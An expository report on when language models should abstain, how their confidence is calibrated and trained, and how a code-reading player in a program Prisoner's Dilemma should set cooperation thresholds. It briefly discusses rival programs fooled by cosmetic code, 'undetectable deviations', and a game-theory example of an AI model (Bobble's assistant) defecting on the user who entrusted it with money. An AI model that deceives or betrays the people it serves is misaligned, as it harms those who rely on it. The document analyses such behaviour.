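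The rewards used in training may explain this. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, then $L$ is zero, the break-even confidence is zero, and a guess is always worth making. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Its break-even confidence is 50%, still far below SV-COMP's 94.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a series of models saved at successive stages of training, where abstention got worse after the stage that rewards answers a computer can verify.

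Pan and colleagues also ran newer models on parts of AbstentionBench. The table shows how often each model declined to answer when it should have.

| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Maths problem with a detail missing | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Answer changed after training | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

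The samples were small, so the gap between 62.3% and 67.9% is probably only three questions. Still, all three models missed about a third of the maths problems with missing details, which are the closest match to a program with a missing module. Unlike the others, the questions in the last row have answers, which the models may not have learnt. That row may also understate the models' caution, since they are newer than the benchmark and could know some of the updated answers.

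Models often notice that something is missing and answer anyway. One problem in *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) involves a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem never gives the opening rate. A model may point this out in its reasoning, then assume a rate and state an exact price. When Qwen3-4B noted a missing premise in its reasoning, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but still declined to answer less often than people did on similar questions.

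Since the model has often already detected the flaw in an unanswerable question, a simple instruction can help a lot. Li and Gu added two sentences telling Qwen3-4B to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. The share of unanswerable questions it handled correctly rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%. Without the added instruction, ten rounds of training on the payphone problem alone raised the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly to 86.1%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell to 87.1%.

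Not all of the latest models answer everything. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Astra declined 63.0% of the questions even when the right answer was among the choices. When a wrong choice replaced the right answer, its rate of declining rose by 11.1 percentage points, the largest increase of any model and above the average of 5 points. If Astra still declined every question it had declined before, removing the right answer stopped it from answering only about 30% of the questions it had previously attempted. A model can therefore decline often without being good at recognising when a question has no right answer.

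More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which paired images with instructions for a robot, GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. The study's models abstained mostly when the object in the instruction was clearly absent, and seldom when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

A player should therefore treat the two reasons for declining separately. If the rival's code depends on something missing, telling the model to look for gaps is likely to help, because the gap is visible in the text. If the code is complete but too hard to judge, the text may contain no such sign. The SV-COMP prompt invited models to decline, but three of the four reasoning models did so on 2% of programs or fewer. For hard but complete programs, a player needs an outside measure of confidence, such as agreement among repeated answers, and a rule for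 how much agreement to require.

### A rule with a statistical guarantee

The ten-vote rule requires full agreement but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses its threshold so that there is a guarantee. Its rule decides whether a model should attempt to write a program. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed refusing a task when 20 sampled programs differed too much in text and structure, but without a guarantee about the remaining errors.

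The first step is to define the risk of attempting a task. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs are correct, the chance that $k$ of them chosen at random are all wrong is

$$H@k = \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

By default, Zhou and colleagues use $k = 3$ and tolerate a risk of 20%. A task meets that standard if at least 27 of 64 samples are correct.

On a new task, nobody knows which samples are correct, so the second step measures how much they agree. The model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases. Like Code-MUE, the method compares the programs by running them, and it attempts the task only if a large enough share of them behave identically. Another version sets a limit on entropy instead.

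Bad tests can make correct programs seem to disagree. Suppose the task is to find the $n$-th Fibonacci number, and a test uses a negative $n$. One correct program might report an error, another return 0, and a third call itself until it crashes. The method therefore drops tests on which too many programs crash, and then drops some of the remaining tests whose outputs vary most. It limits the number dropped in the second step because varied outputs can also mean that the model can't solve the task.

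The third step sets the agreement threshold, using a calibration set of tasks with trusted tests. For each candidate threshold, the researchers calculate the average risk, counting a declined task as zero. The threshold passes if such a low average would be unlikely enough when the true risk is above 20%. Since one of many bad thresholds could pass by luck, the standard gets stricter as the number of candidates grows. With 20 candidates and an overall error chance of 10%, a simple correction allows each candidate a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly.

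A small calibration set can make the rule decline tasks that it could safely have attempted. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound such probabilities, a threshold tested on 600 tasks would pass at the 0.5% level if its average risk were 13.4% or less. With 98 tasks, roughly the number that Zhou and colleagues had from HumanEval, the average would have to be 3.6% or less.

A threshold that passes is guaranteed, with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration tasks, to have an average risk of at most 20% on new tasks. This average includes declined tasks, which count as zero risk, so if the rule declines 30% of tasks, the average risk on those it attempts could be as high as 29%. The guarantee also covers only the average, so Zhou and colleagues are wrong to describe it as applying to each new task with 90% probability. For example, a rule that attempted 20 hopeless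 tasks out of 100 and had no risk on the other 80 would still meet the 20% limit.

In the experiments, the method usually kept the risk of individual tasks below the limit too. On MBPP, it declined about 30% of tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder, while a rule based on token probabilities had to decline more than 80% to control the risk. The method still made many errors. On HumanEval, 73% of the tasks it declined for the same model were ones the model should have declined, and its F1 score of 0.54 implies that it declined only about 43% of all such tasks.

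A reader of existing code could use the same procedure with less work, because its verdicts are single words and don't require writing tests or grouping programs. The player would collect programs whose behaviour it could establish by running them, ask the reader about each one ten times, and test different levels of agreement. The risk should be defined as the chance that a single verdict is wrong, because a player can't use a guarantee that one of three verdicts is right without knowing which one.

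Suppose the player wants accepted verdicts to be right more than 16/17 (94.1%) of the time, the bar from SV-COMP. If the threshold is fixed in advance, 38 accepted verdicts without a mistake are enough to establish this at 90% confidence, because a reader at or below the bar would get all 38 right at most 10% of the time. If the player chooses among 20 thresholds, the simple correction raises the number to 88.

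The guarantee holds only if new programs are drawn independently from the same source as the calibration programs. Zhou and colleagues tested a mild departure from this condition by calibrating on MBPP and applying the rule to HumanEval. The risk stayed mostly within the limit, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the share of refusals that were justified fell from 73% to 41%. A larger change in the mix of programs could break the guarantee. For example, a threshold set on the SV-COMP collection would carry no guarantee for a stream of multi-threaded programs, let alone for code that someone had chosen to fool the model.

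## What makes a model's confidence more accurate?

A rule for declining to answer depends on accurate confidence. Platt scaling corrects the level of confidence but doesn't change how answers are ranked by it, and *When to Answer and When to Defer* reports that calibration methods for code models often fail to improve that ranking. Improving it takes more information, which can come from the program, such as its length or complexity, and from training the model to report its uncertainty.

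### Calibration within groups

Suppose a model judges 200 programs, gives 80% confidence every time and is right on 160. It is calibrated overall. But if it is right on 95 of the 100 short programs and only 65 of the 100 long ones, it is overconfident by 15 points on the long programs, and a player who mostly faces long programs will trust it too much.

Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within chosen groups as well as overall. The groups can overlap, so one program can count as both long and complex. The standard algorithm starts from a collection of answers already marked right or wrong, and repeats three steps:

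1. For each group and level of confidence, calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy.
2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the collection.
3. Shift the confidence of those answers by the gap.

The algorithm stops when the remaining errors are within a set tolerance. In the example, it lowers confidence on the long programs to 65% and raises it on the short ones to 95%. Each shift reduces the Brier score by that group's weighted squared error, 0.5 × 0.15², or 0.01125, so the score falls from 0.16 to 0.1375. AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73 because confidence now depends on length, whereas Platt scaling would have left both scores unchanged.

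Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, tested the idea on models judging their own code. Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten solutions to each problem in three benchmarks. The starting confidence was an average of the token probabilities, including reasoning tokens. The groups were based on complexity, length and programming language. The table averages the skill scores over the eight usable combinations of model and benchmark.

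| Method | Uses groups | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.73 |
| Platt scaling | No | 0.15 |
| Standard multicalibration | Yes | −0.30 |
| Grouped linear binning | Yes | 0.35 |
| Regression with a fixed adjustment per group | Yes | 0.36 |

The standard algorithm did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight combinations. It may have stopped too early, because the tolerance of 0.05 used by Campos and colleagues allows a typical gap of 22 points in a group that covers the whole collection. They instead warn that the algorithm can overfit small groups. Grouped linear binning works better because it fits a curve over a wide range of confidence instead of shifting one narrow level at a time, and it stops when it no longer improves results on separate validation data.

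Scaling misses errors that appear within groups. These errors are the typical gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen3-Coder on McEval, a benchmark covering 40 languages.

| Group | No correction | Platt scaling | Grouped linear binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| High complexity | 51 | 22 | 8 |
| Long code | 39 | 8 | 5 |
| Python | 25 | 23 | 16 |
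| Rust | 75 | 50 | 19 |

Platt scaling left a large calibration error on complex code but almost none on long code, so length mattered less here than in the invented example. Grouping by programming language was more useful than any other single grouping, but it would not help in a tournament where everyone submits Python.

Grouping still helped on LiveCodeBench, which contains only Python problems. Qwen3-Coder's skill score there rose from 0.38 with Platt scaling to 0.48 with grouped linear binning. GPT-OSS's score rose from 0.19 to 0.76, but that model failed mostly by producing no executable code. Grouping by code length could easily detect those failures, but a player judging a rival's program does not have that cue.

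Grouping improved discrimination more than calibration. When Campos and colleagues excluded outputs without code, a simple correction without groups gave Qwen3-Coder an ECE of 0.050 and a skill score of 0.28 on LiveCodeBench. Grouped linear binning raised the skill score to 0.42, though its ECE was slightly worse at 0.069.

Groups can also be based on the model's reasoning. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions after correcting its confidence by topic. Where confidence was between 70% and 80%, it averaged 76% and accuracy was 75%. Within that range, however, accuracy was 50% where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 91% elsewhere. Adding groups based on reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four question-answering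 benchmarks. When a model is judging a program, a similar group might be the cases where it counts the Cs twice and gets different totals.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The alternative to multicalibration, which leaves the model unchanged, is to train the model differently. The usual reward, a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, encourages guessing. It also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so there is no penalty for attaching 99% to every answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that training with this reward raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on contest mathematics from 0.88 to above 0.98.

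Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence $q$, the reward is $y - (q-y)^2$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[R] &= p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \\
&= p^2 - (q-p)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Since $p^2$ is never negative, the model still gains nothing by declining. It learns to attempt every question and report its confidence accurately, and the player can then set a confidence threshold.

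The reward needs both parts. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another standard measure that rewards honest forecasts, brings the problem back, because a deliberately wrong answer would then earn more than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

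Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions, some with the necessary evidence removed, and also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
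| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty improved both calibration and discrimination, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, the model kept the gain in discrimination but lost much of the gain in calibration. Prompting helped much less than training. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34.

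In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward in a different algebraic form. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The final Brier score of 0.166 is about 28% lower (better) than the score from giving every answer the same 35.8% confidence, so the training did more than lower the model's confidence across the board.

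They also trained a model to write a marker when it became unsure during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored zero with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A model predicting what a program will do could write a similar marker when it becomes unsure what a loop has done.

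### Confidence from a trained readout

Training a model to give calibrated confidence can make its answers less accurate. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the weight of the Brier penalty tended to improve either accuracy or calibration while worsening the other, and no setting consistently improved both.

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy can conflict with reducing overconfidence. Right answers tend to carry higher confidence, so a training step that makes them more common also raises average confidence. Their proof holds accuracy fixed while confidence changes, so it may overstate the conflict. They propose rewarding the answer and the confidence figure separately. On five mathematics benchmarks, this cut Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary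 training.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps a single reward but asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalizes a mismatch between the two confidence scores when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. On those subjects, ECE was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the Brier penalty alone, and AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66.

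Part of the calibration gain may come from a bias towards caution. With these extra penalties, a model no longer scores highest on average by stating its true chance of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 0.5, a model with an 80% chance of being right would score highest by stating about 74%. This caution helps on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

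*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written figure. After answering and analysing its uncertainty, the model reaches a point where it must choose between two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. Its confidence is the probability of the "high" token as a share of the two:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

When a model writes its confidence as a figure, it samples that figure at random, which adds error. A model that writes 70% half the time and 90% half the time has a Brier score 0.01 worse than one that always reports 80%. Training can also adjust the readout directly, but it can only reward or penalize a written figure after the model has produced it.

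The training target for the readout is the average of an attempt's outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the success rate of the whole group of attempts. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one. The table compares the methods on writing code, with Qwen3-8B as the starting model.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
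| Reward for correctness | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| Separate rewards | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| Correctness reward, confidence component added later | 59.9% | 0.125 | 0.832 |
| Trained readout | 61.4% | 0.052 | 0.869 |

The last two rows come from single training runs and the others are averages of three, so small differences between rows mean little. The component added later reached an AUROC of 0.832, so much of the improvement in discrimination was possible without changing how the model learned to answer.

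The readout also offers more confidence thresholds to choose from. On code it produced 932 distinct confidence levels, compared with 12 for the Brier penalty. Among the most confident half of each model's answers, about 12% were wrong with the readout, 19% with the Brier penalty and 20% with ordinary training.

The same study tested models on code after training them only on mathematics. With the Brier penalty, ECE was 0.228, about three times as high as after training on code, but AUROC fell only from 0.815 to 0.792. As with the factual questions, the ranking of answers by confidence carried over better than the level of confidence. A user could therefore take a model trained on another subject and correct its confidence levels with a modest set of programs whose correct answers are known.

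### A failed attempt to teach confidence

Cacioli taught Gemma to state its own success rate with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, instead of training by reward. Gemma attempted each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and its target confidence ranged from 5% for questions it always got wrong to 95% for questions it always got right. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but unlike agreement among a model's answers, it requires known correct answers.

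Cacioli preregistered the method and the stopping criteria. The plan excluded questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model those answers. This removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model never got right. The training made the model's stated confidence less informative and lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and Cacioli stopped the experiment as the preregistered criteria required.

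With the missing questions restored, AUROC reached 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. The model's confidence was still too extreme, since answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time and those given 5% were right 22% of the time.

After the repair, accuracy was still 7.5 points below its starting level, and AUROC was only 0.616 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was not in the training data. Cacioli designed the repair after seeing the first result, so its results are weaker evidence than those of the registered test.

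### Training on programs that supply their own answers

Of the methods compared here, only Platt scaling appears to have a published test on predicting what an existing program does.

| Method | What it needs | Calibration | Discrimination | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Marked answers | Improves | Usually unchanged | Output prediction, writing code |
| Multicalibration | Marked answers in every group | Improves | Improves if groups predict errors | Writing code, factual questions |
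| Brier penalty | Checkable questions and a trainable model | Improves, less so on new subjects | Improves | Factual questions, mathematics, writing code |
| Trained readout | The same, plus token probabilities | Improves | Improves | Mathematics, writing code |
| Fine-tuning on success rates | Ten marked answers per question | Figures remain too extreme | Improves with low-confidence examples | Trivia, multiple-choice questions |

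Data for improving calibration is unusually easy to collect for code, because running a program shows what it does, provided it can be run safely. A thousand programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma make a million ordered pairs, counting games against copies, and running each pair shows what one program does when it reads the other. The pairs aren't independent, because each program appears in many of them, so variety among the programs matters more than the number of games. Random strategies can be included too. Each run gives only one outcome, but over many runs the average Brier penalty is lowest when the model reports the true probability.

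Researchers already use the results of running programs to train models to make more accurate predictions. *ExecVerify* (2026) rewards a model for correctly predicting individual steps of a program's run. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models to predict the outputs of programs, including their own, and finds that learning to solve programming problems at the same time makes the predictions less accurate.

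*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic on the results of running code so that it can rank programs before anyone runs them, which is closer to what a player needs. The critic's scores then help train a model that writes code, weighted by how well they match the real results. Adding a Brier penalty to any of this training would require no extra labels, because the result used to check an answer can also be used to score the model's confidence in it.

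The choice of programs would need care. Cacioli's first attempt shows the danger of leaving out the cases a model gets wrong. Multicalibration also needs enough programs in each group. With only 20 complex programs, an estimated accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 2 points for 500. Programs that are too slow or too dangerous to run would be missing, although these are the rival programs a player most needs a model to judge.

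## How sure should a player be before it cooperates?

A player that has read a rival's code must choose whether to submit a program that cooperates or one that defects. How confident it must be to cooperate depends on the payoffs and two probabilities. Let $a$ be the chance that the rival's program cooperates if the player's program cooperates, and let $b$ be the chance that the rival's program cooperates if the player's program defects. These probabilities can differ because the rival's program reads the player's program before acting.

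With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3 with probability $a$ and nothing otherwise. Defecting earns 5 with probability $b$ and 1 otherwise. The averages are

$$E[\text{cooperate}] = 3a, \qquad E[\text{defect}] = 5b + (1-b) = 1 + 4b,$$

so cooperating pays only if

$$a > \frac{1+4b}{3}.$$

If the rival never cooperates with a defector, $b$ is 0 and $a$ only has to exceed 1/3. If $b$ is 0.25, $a$ has to exceed 2/3. Once $b$ reaches 0.5, $a$ would have to exceed 1, so no level of confidence justifies cooperating.

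### Why "will it cooperate?" is the wrong question

A program can respond to the player's choice in four ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* lists them for a version of the game where one side moves second. The table shows what the player earns against each.

| Rival's program | Player cooperates | Player defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 | Defect |
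| Always defects | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Does the same as the player | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Does the opposite | 0 | 5 | Defect |

Cooperating is the better choice against only one of the four programs. Defecting is better against a program that always cooperates, because the player gets 5 points instead of 3 and the program still cooperates.

Suppose a player is 90% sure that its rival will cooperate with a cooperative program, and the only other possibility is that the rival always defects. If the 90% is for a rival that does whatever the player does, cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 1. If it is for a rival that always cooperates, cooperating still earns 2.7 but defecting earns 4.6. The player should therefore cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, even though it is equally sure in both that the rival will cooperate with a cooperative program.

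SPARC tests each strategy only against a pure cooperator, so a model's score is evidence about $a$ but not $b$. Tit for Tat, which copies its opponent's last move, gets the same label as a program that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could test $b$ by also running the strategies against a pure defector and asking models to predict those results.

A player could instead ask for one probability, $i$, that the rival does the same as the player. If $u$ is the chance that it always cooperates and $o$ the chance that it does the opposite, then $a = u + i$ and $b = u + o$, and the condition for cooperating becomes

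$$3i > 1 + u + 4o.$$

Cooperating is never the better choice if $i$ is below 1/3, and it always is if $i$ is above 5/7 (about 71%). Between those values, the decision depends on what else the rival might be.

The 5/7 threshold also applies if the rival is certainly trying to match the player but sometimes misreads its program. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams, 1975) makes a probabilistic case for cooperation that assumes players can predict each other. If the rival predicts the player correctly with probability $q$, then $a = q$ and $b = 1-q$, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if $q$ is above 5/7. Below that, the player should defect even though the rival is trying to match it.

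Philosophers have proposed conditional strategies that differ on this point. David Gauthier's "constrained maximization" cooperates if the opponent would cooperate in return, so it considers only $a$. Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" also requires that the opponent would defect against a defector. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two do equally well against most familiar programs, but against an unconditional cooperator Danielson's earns 5 and Gauthier's earns 3. DupocBot is like Gauthier's strategy in this respect, since it needs only a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

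### How much the gap between *a* and *b* matters

A rival that ignores the player's program has the same $a$ and $b$, and $3a$ can never exceed $1 + 4a$. Cooperation therefore pays only if the rival's response depends on what the player does. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, derived a condition of this kind to explain why people cooperate in one-off experiments. In their version of the game, a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. A player expects the other to cooperate with probability $\beta$, and believes that if it switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability $\alpha$ and defect too. Cooperating is then rational if and only if

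$$\alpha\beta \times \text{benefit} > \text{cost}.$$

In the notation used here, $a$ is $\beta$ and $b$ is $(1-\alpha)\beta$, so the gap between them is $\alpha\beta$. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, this gap must exceed 1/3 for cooperation to be the better choice. The condition is slightly stricter under the traditional payoffs. There, raising $a$ and $b$ by the same amount makes cooperation less attractive, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

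The value of $b$ also depends on which defecting program the player submits. The letter-counting rival defects against some defecting programs, but it cooperates with one that has a comment full of Cs, so $b$ is 1 for that program. The relevant $b$ is the one for the best defecting program the player could write.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the rival. They prove that if both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are those of the ordinary game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

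A gap between $a$ and $b$ can also come from similarity between the two programs. If the same language model wrote both, the player's decision to cooperate is evidence that the rival made the same decision, even if neither program reads the other. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether such evidence is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists use the conditional probabilities unchanged, while causal decision theorists use the same number for $a$ and $b$ whenever the player's choice has no effect on the rival's, and so defect. The dispute matters less in a program game, because the rival's program reads the player's and the player's choice therefore does affect the rival's.

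### When miscalibration costs something

Overconfidence lowers a player's score only if it moves the player across the threshold for cooperating. GPT-3.5 Turbo stated 98% confidence on a task where it was right 67% of the time. A player that relies on a similarly overconfident model and faces a rival that never cooperates with defectors should cooperate at either confidence level, since both are above 1/3. It would earn 2 points per encounter instead of the nearly 3 it expected, but defecting would have earned only 1.

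Now change the payoff for being exploited from 0 to −20. Cooperating earns $3a - 20(1-a)$, or $23a - 20$, and with $b$ at 0 this beats defecting only if

$$a > \frac{21}{23} \approx 91\%.$$

A player that believes the 98% estimate cooperates, expecting to gain about 2.5 points per encounter, but it loses about 4.6. Defecting would have earned it 1.

The change also reverses which mistake is worse. With the traditional payoffs and $b$ at 0, wrongly defecting (a false rejection) loses 2 points and wrongly cooperating (a false acceptance) loses 1. When the payoff for being exploited is −20, wrongly cooperating loses 21 points and wrongly defecting still loses 2. But that payoff doesn't affect the limit for $b$. Even when $a$ is 1, a player should defect if $b$ is above 0.5.

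Calibration and payoff are only loosely connected, as the three readers from the calibration example show. All three are right 70% of the time. The first two are calibrated, and the third inflates the second's figures. The table shows the player's average payoff when the confidence figures are estimates of $a$ and the player knows $b$ and follows the threshold.

| Case | Threshold for *a* | Always 70% | 95% or 45% | 99% or 90% |
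|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | 33% | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| *b* = 0.25 | 67% | 2.10 | 2.43 | 2.10 |
| *b* = 0, exploited player gets −20 | 91% | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The overconfident reader lowers the player's payoff only in the middle row, where it gives a 90% chance of cooperation to rivals that cooperate 45% of the time. In the bottom row, 90% happens to be just below the threshold, so the player defects and avoids a loss. If the reader had given 92% instead, the average payoff would have dropped to −3.9. The reader that always gives 70% is perfectly calibrated but does worse in the bottom row than the overconfident one, because it can't identify which rivals are worth trusting.

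A player worried about overconfidence might demand more confidence than the payoffs require. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs with a fixed confidence threshold, which they call caution. Each program receives partial information about its opponent and cooperates if it is confident enough that it would do so with full information. With a 50% threshold, populations of these programs reached full cooperation once the information removed 14% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was. With an 80% threshold, the information had to remove 48%, and with a 100% threshold, programs had to know exactly who they faced. These figures come from a library of eight programs and one way of measuring similarity, so the exact levels mean little, but extra caution makes full cooperation harder to reach when information is poor.

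### What a better check is worth

A player who is unsure can often pay to learn more, for instance by running the rival's code in a sandbox or asking a stronger model. Suppose the rival is either a conditional cooperator, with probability $p$, or a program that always defects. Without a check, the player earns the larger of $3p$ and 1. With a perfect check, it cooperates with the conditional cooperators and defects against the rest, for an average of $3p + (1-p)$, or $1 + 2p$. The check is worth the difference:

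$$V(p) = \begin{cases} 2p & \text{if } p \le 1/3 \\ 1-p & \text{if } p > 1/3 \end{cases}$$

Learning for certain what the other program will do is most valuable at the threshold, where it is worth 2/3 of a point. At 5% or 90% confidence it is worth only 0.1, because the player would probably have made the right choice anyway.

A check that misclassifies about 12% of rivals of each kind is still worth about half a point at $p = 1/3$, but it is worth nothing at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.9$, a rival that fails the check still has a 55% chance of being a conditional cooperator, which is well above 1/3, so the player would cooperate whatever the result.

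Overconfidence does more damage here because it also discourages checking by the players who most need it. When being exploited means losing 20 points, a player at 98% confidence values a perfect check at 21 × 0.02, or 0.42 points. If the true probability is 67%, the check would save it 6.9 points per encounter.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) defines the value of simulating a rival in the same way, and then lets the rival respond to the possibility of a check. In its example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from the company Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, they share a $50,000 profit equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk away, or pay $7,000 to check what the assistant will do. Trusting the assistant without checking is better than walking away only if she is more than 80% sure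 it will cooperate. A check is worth the most, $20,000, when she is exactly 80% sure.

In the equilibrium where Alice uses the check, Bobble's assistant defects 7% of the time. A check then saves her an average of 7% of $100,000, or $7,000, which is exactly its price. She checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant without checking, just often enough that Bobble gains nothing by defecting more. If the check became cheaper, Bobble would defect less, but Alice would check just as often. The value of a check therefore depends partly on its price, because the rival chooses $p$. There is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without checking.

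Both sides can gain when a program is inexpensive to check. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, a 2024 follow-up, points out that someone who wants to be trusted might make their program easier to understand, or pay part of the cost of simulating it. In a program game, a rival could do the first by submitting short, plain code.

### Walking away, and Chow's rule

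Suppose the player can also leave the game for a fixed payoff $k$. If $k$ is below 1, leaving is pointless, because defecting always earns at least 1. If $k$ is above 3, the player should never cooperate. In between, cooperating has to beat both alternatives:

$$3a > k \quad \text{and} \quad 3a > 1 + 4b.$$

With $k = 2$, the player should leave if $a$ is below 2/3 and $b$ is below 1/4, because the rival is then too unlikely to cooperate for either cooperating or defecting to average more than 2 points. If $b$ is known to be 0, leaving for 2 points replaces defecting as the best alternative to cooperating, which raises the threshold for cooperating from 1/3 to 2/3.

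Engineers working on pattern recognition faced the same three-way choice when they built machines to read printed characters. A machine could name a character or reject it and pass it to a person, which carried a smaller penalty than a mistake. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for rejecting, now known as Chow's rule. In the simplest case, there are two possible answers, and the penalty is 1 for a mistake and $c$ for a rejection. The machine should reject when the probability of the first answer lies between $c$ and $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.2, it answers only when that probability is above 80% or below 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond those limits. Much of a reader's miscalibration is therefore harmless, since 88% and 96%, for example, lead to the same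 answer.

The general version of the rule, in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), is to reject when the expected loss from answering is at least $c$. This also tells a player when to buy a perfect check. If the loss is the number of points by which the player falls short of its best response, the smallest expected loss is $2p$ from defecting or $1-p$ from cooperating, and that is exactly the value of the check. So if the check costs $c$, the player should buy it when

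$$\frac{c}{2} < p < 1-c.$$

If checking reduces a player's payoff by 0.2, the player should check when it is between 10% and 80% sure that the other player is a conditional cooperator. It should cooperate above that range and defect below it. The range extends closer to 0% than to 100% because defecting against a conditional cooperator loses twice as much as cooperating with a defector. The range disappears if checking reduces the payoff by 2/3.

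Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, the assumption that readers of code most often break. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that the rule is no longer the best when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each answer. A player could likewise demand more confidence for "cooperates" than for "defects" if most of its reader's mistakes are predicting cooperation from a program that defects.

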